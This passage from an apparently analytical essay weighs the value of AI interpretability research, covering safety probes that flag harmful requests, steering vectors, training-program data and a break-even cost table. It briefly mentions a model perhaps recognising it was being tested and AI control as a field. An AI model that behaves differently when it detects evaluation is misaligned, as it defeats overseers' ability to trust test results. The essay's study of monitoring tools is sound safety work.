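The probes that now protect commercial models build on that work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different parts of Anthropic's safeguards for Claude reduced the computing they needed. Using the more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges, together with some engineering improvements, cut it by a factor of 5.4. Adding linear probes cut it by a further factor of 8. Without needing to know about any circuit, the researchers made the probes more reliable by averaging scores over neighboring tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a refusal.

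Google's probes draw more on recent interpretability research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A basic linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. If one token in 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Kramár and colleagues trace this design to a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used it as a stronger baseline to compare with sparse autoencoders. Google's version, which also scans the text in windows of ten tokens, performed about as well as a language model monitor at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

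So a study that found sparse autoencoders disappointing also helped Google build a better probe. Google might have made some of the later improvements without interpretability researchers, though. The team gave a simple attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and improve them. AlphaEvolve independently produced designs much like one the researchers had developed, which uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

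### Steering vectors

The usual method for making a steering vector comes from image generation. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) describes adding glasses to a picture of a face by averaging the model's internal representations of faces with glasses, subtracting the average for faces without them, and adding the difference to the representation of the new face. The method already had the familiar weakness of picking up traits that went together in the data, so a vector for being a man also tended to add a mustache.

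The method took longer to reach language models. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports vectors that made GPT-2 write a particular sentence, but each sentence needed its own search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues avoided the search by recording a model's activations for "Love" and for "Hate", subtracting one from the other, and adding a multiple of the difference while the model ran. A similar vector for weddings raised the share of texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Rimsky and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs of prompts in 2024, which brought the method very close to the 2015 calculation.

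Li and colleagues independently developed a method similar to Turner and colleagues' in 2023 and used it to make models more truthful. Li's group used linear probes to decide which attention heads to change, and Turner's group relied on a description of the transformer that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021. Both groups were already studying models' internals, so their independent work doesn't show that engineers with no interest in interpretability would have discovered the method as soon.

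MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, asked its mentors what their mentoring had achieved that would not have happened otherwise. In the program's retrospective on winter 2023–24, one mentor named "the whole line of steering vectors" and some interpretability work on mazes. This is one person's view of their own influence, but it connects steering to the field's training programs.

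Interpretability research has helped explain why steering works more than it has helped people decide how to apply it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's success to models representing concepts such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as directions, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence. Choosing where to add a vector still takes a lot of trial and error. Turner and colleagues tried the wedding vector at each layer and found it worked best around the sixth. The same vector can also have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

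The field's larger contribution may be knowing which problems to work on. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple vector, but someone first had to ask whether the model got perfect scores because it recognized that it was being tested. Newer tools such as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders owe even more to the field, and probably no one else would have built them by now, but they have a much shorter record of practical use.

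### What the same people could have done instead

In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda named several alternatives to interpretability. One is AI control, which is meant to prevent a model from causing harm even if it tries to, and another is scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work too difficult for them to check directly. He also mentioned building model organisms and making models more resistant to attack. He said interpretability is too popular partly because its puzzles are absorbing and partly because its teaching materials are better.

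But Nanda also thinks people in AI safety overestimate how easily researchers can switch fields. He says he would be much less effective in another field, since he enjoys quick feedback and finds interpretability problems beautiful. If he is typical, 100 interpretability researchers who moved to AI control would get less done than 100 ordinary AI control researchers.

MATS provides the best evidence that interpretability displaced other work. In winter 2023–24, 52% of its scholars' talks involved interpretability, and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability. The program didn't have enough money to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so each interpretability project took a place from another project. MATS decided that interpretability's share was too high, and by winter 2025 it had reduced that share in favor of evaluations, oversight and control. That season, 87 prospective mentors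 asked for 223 scholars, and the program had room for about 80.

Some of those requests were for interpretability too, but judging by the numbers, a shortage of other projects probably wasn't the main obstacle. It isn't clear from the numbers whether the same people would have been happy to switch. Mentors choose their own scholars, so MATS may have changed its mix of topics largely by admitting different applicants.

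There is no comparable evidence for company researchers, who account for most of the spending. But Engels, Conmy and Nanda had all worked on sparse autoencoders before they helped develop the Gemini probes, so interpretability researchers who moved to simpler methods could still use some of what they had learned.

### Did interpretability bring people into safety?

Interpretability may have partly made up for this by attracting people who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety. It is popular with students. *ARENA 2.0* reports that participants in the ARENA training program gave the section on transformers and mechanistic interpretability the best reviews, with a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure.

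MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done without the program. About 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. But 24% would have done alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% with one. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of those who answered thought it at least possible that their publication had depended on the program. These figures cover every research topic, so they don't show what interpretability contributed.

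They are also weak evidence about MATS itself. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programs, found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only 46% of MATS alumni answered the survey, and 30% said they would have joined without a stipend. Such committed people might well have entered the field without MATS.

The audit adds that placing someone in a job expands the field only if that person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. If each condition is true half the time, and the two are unrelated, 100 placements add only 25 researchers. MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers faster, which would still be valuable if they were going to arrive eventually.

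One proposal is to compare applicants who narrowly got into a program with those who narrowly missed, then check who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Programs already have the application scores this requires. To test the claim about interpretability, they would also need to find out whether the people it attracted would otherwise have applied to work on something else. Interpretability plausibly brought some people into AI safety, but nobody can yet say whether they offset the loss of those it drew away from other safety work.

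### Better models and help to other sciences

The clearest spillover is in model design. Orgad and colleagues say that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a state space model. State space models keep a fixed-size summary and update it with every token. Traditional versions update it in the same way whatever the token is, so they can lose a detail needed later, such as a surname, while Mamba's updates depend on the token. Potts gives two related designs, H3 and BASED, as other examples of this influence. Interpretability findings also inspired representation fine-tuning, which adapts a model by learning changes to its activations without changing its weights.

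Such cases seem to be uncommon. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, who found that interpretability papers influence other researchers mostly through their ideas. Most of the citations they examined did not credit a paper with changing how anyone trains, designs or tests models.

There is less evidence from the sciences. The chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero are among the better-tested examples, because expert players could learn them. In medicine, researchers have used activation patching to look for signs that a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic group. Companies such as Goodfire also study biological models with scientific partners, but a pattern inside such a model is only a hypothesis about biology until someone tests it in a laboratory. Orgad and colleagues classify several papers on verifying scientific models as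 proposing a specific use without showing that it works.

Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may consider a better architecture harmful. Segerie and others raised this "dual use" objection. If induction heads helped researchers design Mamba, then on this view their discovery did harm as well as good. The study of citations suggests that both effects have been limited, because interpretability rarely seems to change how developers build models. Citations don't capture what companies do privately, however, so both effects could be larger than they look.

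### A break-even calculation

Suppose *C* is the cost of the research, *V* is the value of all the useful results associated with it, and *s* is the share of that value that would have arrived anyway. The spending added (1 − *s*) × *V*, so it breaks even when

*V* = *C* / (1 − *s*).

The rough estimate of spending through 2025 was $200 million, with a low case of $70 million and a high case of $640 million. The table gives the value the results would need to have in each case. The shares are assumptions.

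| Share that would have arrived anyway | Value needed if cost was $70 million | Value needed if cost was $200 million | Value needed if cost was $640 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70 million | $200 million | $640 million |
| 50% | $140 million | $400 million | $1.28 billion |
| 75% | $280 million | $800 million | $2.56 billion |
| 90% | $700 million | $2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 95% | $1.4 billion | $4 billion | $12.8 billion |

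If the results are worth $1 billion and cost $200 million, the spending breaks even when 80% of their value would have come without it. If that share was 75%, the spending added $250 million in value, for a net gain of $50 million; if it was 90%, the spending added $100 million, for a net loss of $100 million. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore disagree about whether the spending was worthwhile because one estimates 75% and the other 90%. We can't distinguish between those estimates from the history of probes and steering vectors.

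Anthropic's probes give some idea of what a practical result might be worth. An earlier version of the company's classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run a model. The baseline that Cunningham and colleagues improved on needed about 50% more computing than that, so it would have added roughly 35%. Without probes, they cut this by a factor of 5.4, to 6.4%. Adding probes cut it by a further factor of 8, to 0.8%. If such classifiers covered usage that cost $1 billion a year to run, the probes would save about $56 million a year. This assumes that the percentages carry over from one model to another, which may not be quite right.

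Probes provide the most easily measured benefit, but interpretability research has one of the weakest claims to credit for them, because they would probably have been developed without it, only later. If the research brought them forward by two years, it can be credited with two years of savings, or $112 million in this example. If it brought them forward by three months, the figure is $14 million.

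*V* should also include any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. That could be worth far more than cheaper monitoring, but nobody can measure it yet. Breaking even is also a low standard for a donor who could have paid for other safety research. If that research would have returned $2 for every dollar, all the values in the table double.

### What AI companies could publish

AI companies could narrow these ranges a lot without revealing how their models work. The most useful disclosures would be:

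- **Spending by type of research**, including computing. The high estimate of total cost is now about nine times the low one, and nobody outside the companies can separate the cost of sparse autoencoders from that of probes.
- **Performance with and without the interpretability component.** Cunningham and colleagues did this when they reported the cost of their system without probes. Few other claims about practical uses come with such a direct comparison.
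- **The history of each safety finding**, including what prompted the search, which simpler methods people tried first and how long each one took.
- **Audits with a fairer comparison.** One team should get the training data but no access to the model's internals, which no team had in Anthropic's 2025 exercise.
- **Decisions that changed because of a finding**, along with the number of findings that changed nothing. A list of successes alone would make the return look higher than it was.
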